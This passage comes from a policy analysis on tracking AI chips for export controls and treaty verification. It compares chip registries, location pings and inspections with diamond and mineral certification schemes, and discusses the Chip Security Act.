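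How much this matters depends on the opponent. A smuggling ring would have to extract a key from each chip it sold, which might cost more than the chip was worth to it. A government that wanted to break a treaty could assign a national laboratory to the problem, and it would also control the buildings where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest low-tech inspections, in which international inspectors count chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start immediately, but they need access to data centres, which governments may not want to grant.

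Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because training can increasingly be split between several small data centres instead of running in one large one. They suggest first recording chips where they are easiest to count, at the factory or in a declared data centre, and monitoring them continuously from then on.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel proposed identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key, so that copying the key would no longer be enough to impersonate the chip. In small-scale tests, their method recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy.

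That is promising, but a registry would have to do the same for millions of chips. If the method wrongly rejected one genuine chip in 10,000, checking a million chips would produce about 100 false alarms. Researchers would also have to show that the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, and that another computer cannot imitate it in time to answer a ping.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

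In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise of CSET and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of how well different location checks would help enforce American export controls. Feldgoise explained the results in his interview with Tavenner.

The study covers five types of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The researchers judged each type of check on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

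Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The Super Micro allegations show why security matters, since people who can stage replicas for a visiting auditor could also stage them for a video call.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

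A result that holds in every scenario does not depend on one particular estimate of wages or the smuggling rate, but a simulation can only vary the factors its designers included. If smugglers found a cheap way to defeat pings that the model left out, the comparison would change. Nobody has yet run either method on a large number of exported chips, so the researchers had no full-scale results to compare with the model.

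Feldgoise also says pings have "serious limitations". Some follow from how the method works. Pings cannot test a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet, as in some secure data centres. They also give only a rough distance and do not show who is using the chip.

The researchers therefore see inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. They recommend that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria. They expect location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says the added cost would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

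### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, it would require "chip security mechanisms" on exported chips in two categories of the American control list, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

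Despite the name, a mechanism need not be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from that July, gave several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certification by a company with American headquarters that it still has secure control of the chips
- pings through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves

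The second option would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. It also provides the weakest evidence, because the company vouches for itself.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the law's passage, the Commerce Secretary must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only with techniques feasible when the law passes. Those qualifications give the Commerce Department a good deal of room to accept a weak method.

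Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly criticises the bill's audit option for requiring "periodic" rather than random audits. A data centre might know when inspectors were coming and have time to hide the evidence. The sampling formula also works only if the data centre cannot predict which chips inspectors will ask to see. The Commerce Department could fix both problems in its regulations by requiring short notice and random selection.

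Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, but the one-year limit looks realistic for simple methods. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could put in place in about a year. New hardware would take longer to design and manufacture.

In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a chip security section to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The proposal would have the Commerce Secretary begin an assessment as soon as the law passes, to identify ways of verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip (Huizenga, 2026). The word "accessed" could extend the assessment beyond chips' location to their remote use.

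*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by mid-July, Senate negotiators were planning to add the Chip Security Act to their version of the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment.

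On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how many of the company's chips smugglers may have diverted to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the measures to the defence bill, and that only Scott's approval was still needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the bill's final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

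### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said of the technical requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral.

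There is also public evidence that the basic method works. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

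A demonstration on a few chips does not show how often honest owners would fail the test because of slow networks, or how many chips criminals could disguise. But a government could learn both by starting with a limited number of large data centres, so the association's objection is a stronger argument for a trial than for doing nothing.

Another objection is that a chip's location reveals little by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is right, because a location check cannot distinguish between the two. But American rules now have a separate licence requirement for remote use, and a location check would still help with the many chips that smugglers physically move.

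### Security, privacy and foreign trust

Some critics worry that location features would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that these features could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a similar argument and complains that moving the bill through the defence package has limited debate.

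The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that pings create neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It says they only confirm roughly where a chip is and cannot show which model the chip is training or what data it is processing. The group adds that chip operators already monitor power consumption and temperature, which reveal more than a chip's region does.

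This answers the privacy concern well, at least for large data centres. Companies own them, the buildings are hard to hide, and officials would learn little from a location accurate only to several hundred kilometres that they could not find in a business directory. Privacy would matter more if the rules covered chips that individuals own, which is why Sastry and colleagues want to focus on large operators.

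Limiting the software to signing random numbers only partly answers the security objection, because it can still contain mistakes that an attacker might exploit for something else. A small program that uses security features already on the chip adds less risk than new hardware that can also shut the chip down. Data centres that cannot accept any outside connection could choose on-site audits, which the bill allows.

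China objects as well. In July 2025 its government summoned Nvidia representatives over American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported the meeting and an American official's confirmation that Washington was discussing software or physical changes to chips. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence package, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

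The March text applies to exports to any foreign country, so chips that Nvidia sells lawfully in China would also need a security mechanism. China has an interest in opposing a measure meant to stop chips from reaching it, but a Chinese buyer could still reasonably ask what else an American company might install under the same law, much as American officials have asked about Chinese telecoms equipment.

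Buyers in other countries may share that concern. The Semiconductor Industry Association says rushing into "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips, and customers who lost that trust might turn to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia could ease some of these doubts by publishing the location software, so that foreign buyers could confirm that it only answers pings. Under a treaty, each side could also run its own landmark servers so that it wouldn't have to rely on the other's clocks.

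## What the mineral and diamond cases imply for tracing AI chips

AI chips come from far fewer places than minerals and can carry their own identifiers, so some failures of the mineral schemes are less likely to recur with chips. Other failures could be worse, especially if governments want to cheat. The table compares chips with rough diamonds and with the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T).

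| | Rough diamonds | 3T ore | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Large mines, plus diggers in many countries (about 10,000 in Ghana alone) | 4,000–5,000 mines in the DRC alone, counting gold | Fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced chips |
| Can each item be identified? | Only if someone has scanned the stone | No, only the bag | Yes, if the chip holds a secret key or other identifier |
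| Ease of mixing | Easy within a parcel | Very easy, and smelting makes it permanent | Chips stay separate, but many customers can share them |
| Value per kilogram | $470,000–520,000 | About $44 (coltan) | $4,400–10,400 |
| Who signs | The exporting government | Mine officials, then the exporting government | The buyer and the seller |
| Who audits | Other member governments | Auditors in industry programmes | The seller and BIS |
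| Who gains from cheating | Rebels, dealers and governments that tax exports | Armed groups, exporters and transit countries | Smugglers and barred buyers; under a treaty, governments too |

The chip values are rough. Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists a board with eight H100s at 24 kilograms. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, or roughly $10,400 per kilogram of board. A complete rack is worth less per kilogram because it also contains power supplies and cooling equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, citing one unnamed source, puts a rack of 72 newer GB300 chips at $6–6.5 million. The rack weighs 3,000 pounds (1,360 kilograms) according to a vendor's guide, iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, which works out to $4,400 to $4,800 per kilogram.

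For diamonds, the lower figure is the average value of world production in 2025. The higher one comes from India's imports that year, which IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) puts at 106 million carats and about $11 billion.

These values affect how smugglers work. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks. At the values in the table, those servers would have weighed about 50 to 115 tonnes. Rough diamonds worth the same amount would weigh about one tonne, and coltan about 11,600 tonnes, more than four times Rwanda's official annual coltan exports. A courier can hide diamonds in a pocket, but large-scale chip smuggling needs crates, warehouses and freight companies, which leave records. Smugglers can still afford fast transport and large bribes because the chips are so valuable,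 and Scher and Thiergart note that the chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

### False entry at the source

False entry would be much harder with chips than with ore, because inspectors would have far fewer places to watch. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could station inspectors permanently at each of these plants, which no mining scheme could do at its mines.

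The factory can still record the wrong customer. If Huawei obtained two million chips from TSMC through front companies, as alleged, TSMC could have known exactly how many chips it had made without knowing who they were for. A registry needs to check who orders the chips as carefully as it counts them.

A country's own chip industry, such as China's, is a new source of chips that another country's registry would not cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that current American policy could let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies expected Chinese production of at most about half a million comparable chips that year.

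For American export controls, these chips are only a competing supply. Under a treaty, they would be the best opportunity for false entry, because the government hosting the inspectors would also benefit from a low count. If a state makes 400,000 chips a year and declares 5% fewer, it gains 20,000 undeclared chips a year. It could explain the gap as normal variation in the defect rate, just as a large diamond producer could pass off foreign stones as the product of a good season.

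Outside estimates are too rough to reveal a gap of 5%. Epoch AI estimates sales by American companies and by the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, but it says that companies do not disclose exact figures for most chips and that its own estimates are often very uncertain.

A better check would use the factory's purchases. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and only three companies make most of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If a factory buys enough memory for 400,000 chips and declares 380,000, it has to explain the difference. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a register of critical components that would make this comparison possible. It would give inspectors an estimate of output that did not come from the exporter, which officials in Ghana lacked. The check would be weaker if the country also made its own memory, so inspectors would have to cover those factories too.

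Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect them to become feasible only if fewer, simpler chips are enough to break an agreement.

### Chips sold before a registry began

By May 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of them would be easy to register through declarations from five companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total in late 2025. Ghana, by comparison, had registered fewer than two-thirds of its diamond diggers several years after promising to register them.

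The rest would take more work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (They call these chips, but the total suggests they mean H100-equivalents.) Of the remainder, various owners in China hold about 1.1 million, and others, including small companies that researchers could probably identify, hold 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million would still have no known owner.

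Inspectors could look for the buildings instead, but only large ones stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as a site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power needed | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
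| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

A computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. By one assessment, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner deliberately hid the chips, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

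The EU exempted Russian diamonds that dealers had bought before its ban, which lets a dealer reuse an old invoice for a new stone. Chip identifiers would prevent this reuse, because an entry for one chip could not cover another unless someone copied the first chip's key.

But a registry would also have to decide how to treat chips that had already been smuggled when it opened. If it accepted every chip, smugglers would get legitimate papers for theirs. If it treated smuggled chips as contraband, their holders would keep them hidden. An agency enforcing export controls would probably refuse them, since accepting them would reward the people it is trying to stop. A treaty body has a better case for an amnesty, because it needs to know where the chips are more than how they got there. It would have to limit the amnesty to chips made before the announcement, or smugglers would rush to move more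 before registration opened.

Hidden chips become less important as newer chips outperform them, though perhaps slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so an old stockpile could become more dangerous even as it falls behind the newest hardware.

### Laundering through countries that follow the rules

Smugglers could pass off Ivorian diamonds as Ghanaian and Congolese coltan as Rwandan because Ghana and Rwanda had mines of their own. A chip smuggler cannot pass off an Nvidia chip as a Malaysian product, but can declare a false Malaysian end user. Chip tracing is therefore vulnerable to the same kind of fraud, with the end user falsified instead of the mine. The declared destination country also has the same reason to ignore the fraud, since data centres bring investment and the rule being broken is another country's.

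Investigators can get a good estimate of how many AI chips a transit country can use from the electricity supplied to its data centres. An H100 needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. If companies in a country have imported 100,000 H100s but its data centres receive only enough electricity to run 60,000, at least 40,000 must be in storage, switched off or in another country. The electricity company knows how much power each site can draw and usually has no stake in the chip sales. Smugglers could still hide some diversion in a country with plenty of spare capacity, as the tin mine did with its spare quota.

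Chips also have an advantage over minerals because they can transmit information about their location. This works only if the holder keeps the chip connected and running the right software. Scher and colleagues expect tracking through software updates to play only a supporting role, because owners could decline the updates.

A tracing scheme therefore needs a penalty for failing to respond. The Kimberley Process had no automatic penalty for a missing confirmation, and even the United States often failed to send confirmations. For chips, the simplest penalty would be commercial. If a data centre's chips stopped responding and its operator could not explain why, sellers would have to refuse the operator new chips and repairs. This would give a company that wants to keep growing a reason to comply, but it would not deter a shell company set up for one large order.

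A stronger option is to make a chip's performance depend on a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, but it would be almost useless once the licence expired. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes certifying chips that can report their location and limit what barred users can do with them.

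Ansari expects many countries to reject remote disabling of chips because it would give the few chip-making states power over everyone else's infrastructure. CSIS reports that an early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

### Mixed parcels, cut stones and rented chips

Of the problems with tracing minerals, mixing is the one that chips most clearly avoid. *The Rules to Stop the Trade in Blood Diamonds Are Too Weak*, in New Lines Magazine, points out that a Kimberley certificate covers a batch of diamonds, not each stone. Smelters also melt ore from many mines together. Chips remain separate objects, so a registry could use the identity preserved model without the extra storage and production runs that make it expensive for minerals. The registry would lose this advantage if inspectors only counted machines, because the Super Micro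 replicas could take the place of missing ones.

Permitted and barred uses of computing power can mix, however. A data centre can use the same chip for a university in the morning and a barred company in the afternoon. It can also rent 1,000 chips to a local reseller that passes access to half of them on to someone else. The registry would not reveal either use, because every chip would still be in the right rack with the right owner.

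Renting AI chips remotely is therefore the closest counterpart to trading cut diamonds. A polished stone can cross a border without a Kimberley certificate, and a customer abroad can use a rented chip without it crossing the border where officials check licences. The United States extended its licensing to large rentals in November 2026, but the Kimberley Process has never extended its certification to polished stones.

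Chip rentals should also be easier to trace than polished diamonds. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari thinks these records can already be used for monitoring. Diamond-cutting factories keep records too, but it is hard to match them to a finished stone.

Customers can avoid notice by splitting their use among providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large language model, by dividing it into 58 smaller runs. If each run used a different provider, every provider would see an ordinary customer. Smelter auditors miss the same kind of pattern when several smelters each buy a plausible amount under one mine's name. The remedy is to add up what each customer and its affiliates rent from all providers. Providers would have to share information they now keep from competitors,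 and those outside the country imposing the controls might refuse.

Even a complete record of chip rentals would not show where a model goes after it is trained. A company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the model to other computers in any country, whereas a polished diamond remains a single object. Chip tracing can therefore help stop a forbidden training run, but it cannot take back a model that has already been trained.

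### Audits, peer review and vetoes

Smelters passed industry audits even though Global Witness linked their ore to smuggling, and ITSCI loses income when it suspends an exporter. Chip tracing could easily repeat this conflict of interest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would "control the entire verification process themselves" and notify the government only after confirming that someone had diverted a chip. The group presents this as protection against secret government surveillance.

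It would also leave an exporter to decide whether its own customer had cheated. A timed signal leaves less room for judgement than a smelter audit because the delay is measured. But the company could still choose how long to wait for chips that don't respond and how much evidence it needs to confirm a case. Sending BIS the raw results as they arrive would fix this without revealing what the chips are computing.

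Sellers could pay for on-site audits through a common fund, with BIS choosing the auditor. The auditor's fee should not depend on how many chips the seller exports, because the auditor would then lose money by stopping sales.

A government enforcing its own export rules alone has no peers to review it, but allies that adopted the same rules could review one another. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* expresses hope that the act will give allies a model to copy. Ansari reports a related suggestion to learn from the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another. The Kimberley Process shows how such reviews can become less strict over time, because governments that expect to be reviewed have little reason to be tough on others.

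Inspectors from a rival country, by contrast, such as Americans in China or Chinese in the United States, would have strong reasons to search thoroughly. But their hosts might suspect them of spying, and each side might dismiss the other's findings as propaganda. A permanent international staff, with inspectors from both countries on each team, would make it harder for either side to ignore or invent a violation.

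Vetoes are a problem only for international agreements. BIS can tighten a rule without the consent of Malaysia or Nvidia, though both can lobby against it. In the Kimberley Process, the veto preserved whatever arrangement was already in force, first Zimbabwe's membership and then the restrictions on its Marange diamonds. The default when members disagree therefore matters as much as who may vote. An AI agreement could provide that if a member refused an inspection, shipments of new chips to it would stop automatically after, say, 30 days and resume only when the other members agreed, so that a friendly government could not protect the member by blocking a decision.

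### A definition that misses the main harm

The Kimberley definition of conflict diamonds covers rebels but not soldiers who kill miners. Chip rules could leave similar gaps, because they restrict what officials can measure, such as a chip's speed or the number of operations in a training run, which only roughly indicates danger.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Only two of the proposals also cover improvements made after the main training run. Ansari cites research finding that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power. A user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer.

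One government can correct such gaps fairly quickly, as the United States did when it extended its chip controls to rentals, but the Kimberley Process has failed for years to change its definition of conflict diamonds. An AI treaty that fixed its limits permanently would soon be out of date. It would be safer for limits to tighten on a schedule unless members voted to stop them, although a government might hesitate to accept a limit it could not later block.

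Military use is the closest parallel with Marange. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of serious preparation, partly because governments would not reveal enough. Negotiators would be tempted to exempt armies and intelligence agencies to get an agreement at all. The resulting register could trace civilian chips accurately but leave out the uses that worried its members most.

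### One bloc controlling its exports

A group of countries that controls most chip production can write its own rules and refuse to sell to anyone who breaks them. Those trying to evade the rules are mainly smugglers, front companies and barred buyers. The mineral and diamond cases support several requirements for tracing chips under these conditions.

| Requirement | Evidence from minerals and diamonds |
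|---|---|
| One registry for all chip makers and sellers | Exporters that ITSCI suspended could turn to a rival scheme |
| Totals for each buyer and renter across all companies | Smelter auditors usually did not know who else bought from a mine |
| Comparison of a country's imports with its data centres' power supply | Ghana had no independent estimate of what its diggers could produce |
| Location results sent directly to officials | Smelters passed audits while Global Witness linked their ore to smuggling |
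| No further sales until a holder explains missing or silent chips | Ghana's state company returned suspicious diamonds without investigating |
| Reports on who rents the chips | Polished diamonds need no Kimberley certificate |

The bloc should also keep a workable legal route for honest buyers. In the Central African Republic, legal diamond exports recovered after a new buying house arrived, even though most mining areas were still under embargo. Better tracing could also make the rules less sweeping. CNAS (2024) argued that because officials could not tell who held exported chips, the United States had to apply its controls to everyone "in a blanket fashion". A data centre operator that could prove where its chips were might get licences faster.

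Legal sales to China are a harder case. They reduce demand for smuggled chips, but the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that American officials can effectively audit chips that are already in China. A bloc that allowed such sales would have to assume it might lose track of the chips.

The main argument against the effort is that a barred country can make its own chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry. The diamond case seems to support this pessimism, because Russia found other customers after the G7 ban, and better certificates would not have prevented that.

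But the G7 ban was a boycott by buyers, which fails if the seller can find others, and Russia could sell to the Gulf states, India and China. Chip controls are an embargo by sellers, and China has few places to buy the best AI chips other than from the companies under American control. If China's factories make fewer than half as many comparable chips as it could legally import, stopping smuggling would still deprive it of a valuable addition to its supply.

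This reply will weaken as China's production grows. It supports tracing as a way to slow a rival for some years, not to stop it permanently. The registry would still be useful after that, because its records could support an agreement with China if both sides wanted one.

### An agreement whose members might cheat

Under a treaty, the cheater may be the government that runs the customs service, owns the chip factory and controls access to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Rwanda is the closest parallel in the mineral schemes, because its officials hold the tags, sign the certificates and have refused an independent chemical test.

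So no member could certify its own chips. Inspectors from the other side would need permanent access to each member's chip factories, including those that supply only its own market, and to records of the memory and equipment those factories buy. They would also have to test finished chips. Ansari thinks a state could not easily tamper with thousands of chips one by one, but could build a hidden weakness into a whole production run. Those chips would then report a false location at every check, much as a corrupt official can put genuine tags on any bag of minerals.

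Members would have to declare the chips they already hold and, as Scher and colleagues propose, keep nearly all of them at monitored sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. It also notes that tracking chips from owner to owner works even when a cheat spreads them over many small sites, which satellite searches would miss.

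The treaty would need information from people as well as machines to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers and having domestic officials pose as chip dealers to catch smugglers. The diamond cases support this approach. Experts in Dubai could not determine where a parcel of stones came from, while police in Antwerp uncovered a trade in Ivorian diamonds by following people and payments. However, a government that was hiding chips would not investigate its own agents, so whistleblowers need a way to reach the international inspectors directly.

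Inspectors should also publish more than the Kimberley Process, which keeps its reviews confidential. States have stronger reasons for secrecy about AI than about diamonds, because a data centre may handle military or commercial secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each country's chip totals, the number of inspections it refused and any unexplained losses, but keep what the chips are used for confidential.

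Governments may not agree to admit foreign inspectors to their most advanced factories. The Kimberley Process attracted 86 countries partly because it required little of them and let each one block decisions. The countries that do accept inspections may be ones that did not intend to cheat, since a country that does can refuse to join, or hide its chips before joining.

Countries joined the Kimberley Process partly to keep access to the diamond market, and chip makers could put similar pressure on countries that import all their chips. That pressure would not work on the United States, and it works less well on China every year. Those two countries would join a chip-tracing scheme only if they feared each other's AI programmes, or an accident, more than they disliked its inspections.

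Rivals have accepted such terms before. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles made arms control more realistic late in the Cold War and eventually led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty covered objects that inspectors could count, so it is a better precedent for counting declared chips than for verifying what they compute. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious work could make this possible.

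The inspections can also miss some chips, as long as they make it likely that a member would be caught before it had hidden enough to matter. If that threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents, factory records, satellites and whistleblowers together have a reasonable chance of exposing the member in time. If it is 1,000, a determined government could probably hide that many. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion, but they don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so the problem is probably harder than their analysis suggests.

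Delay makes such an agreement harder. Governments could require security features built into chips while chip making is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration might erode between about 2032 and 2036. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a treaty signed in the next few years would have to start with inspectors, cameras and hand counts.
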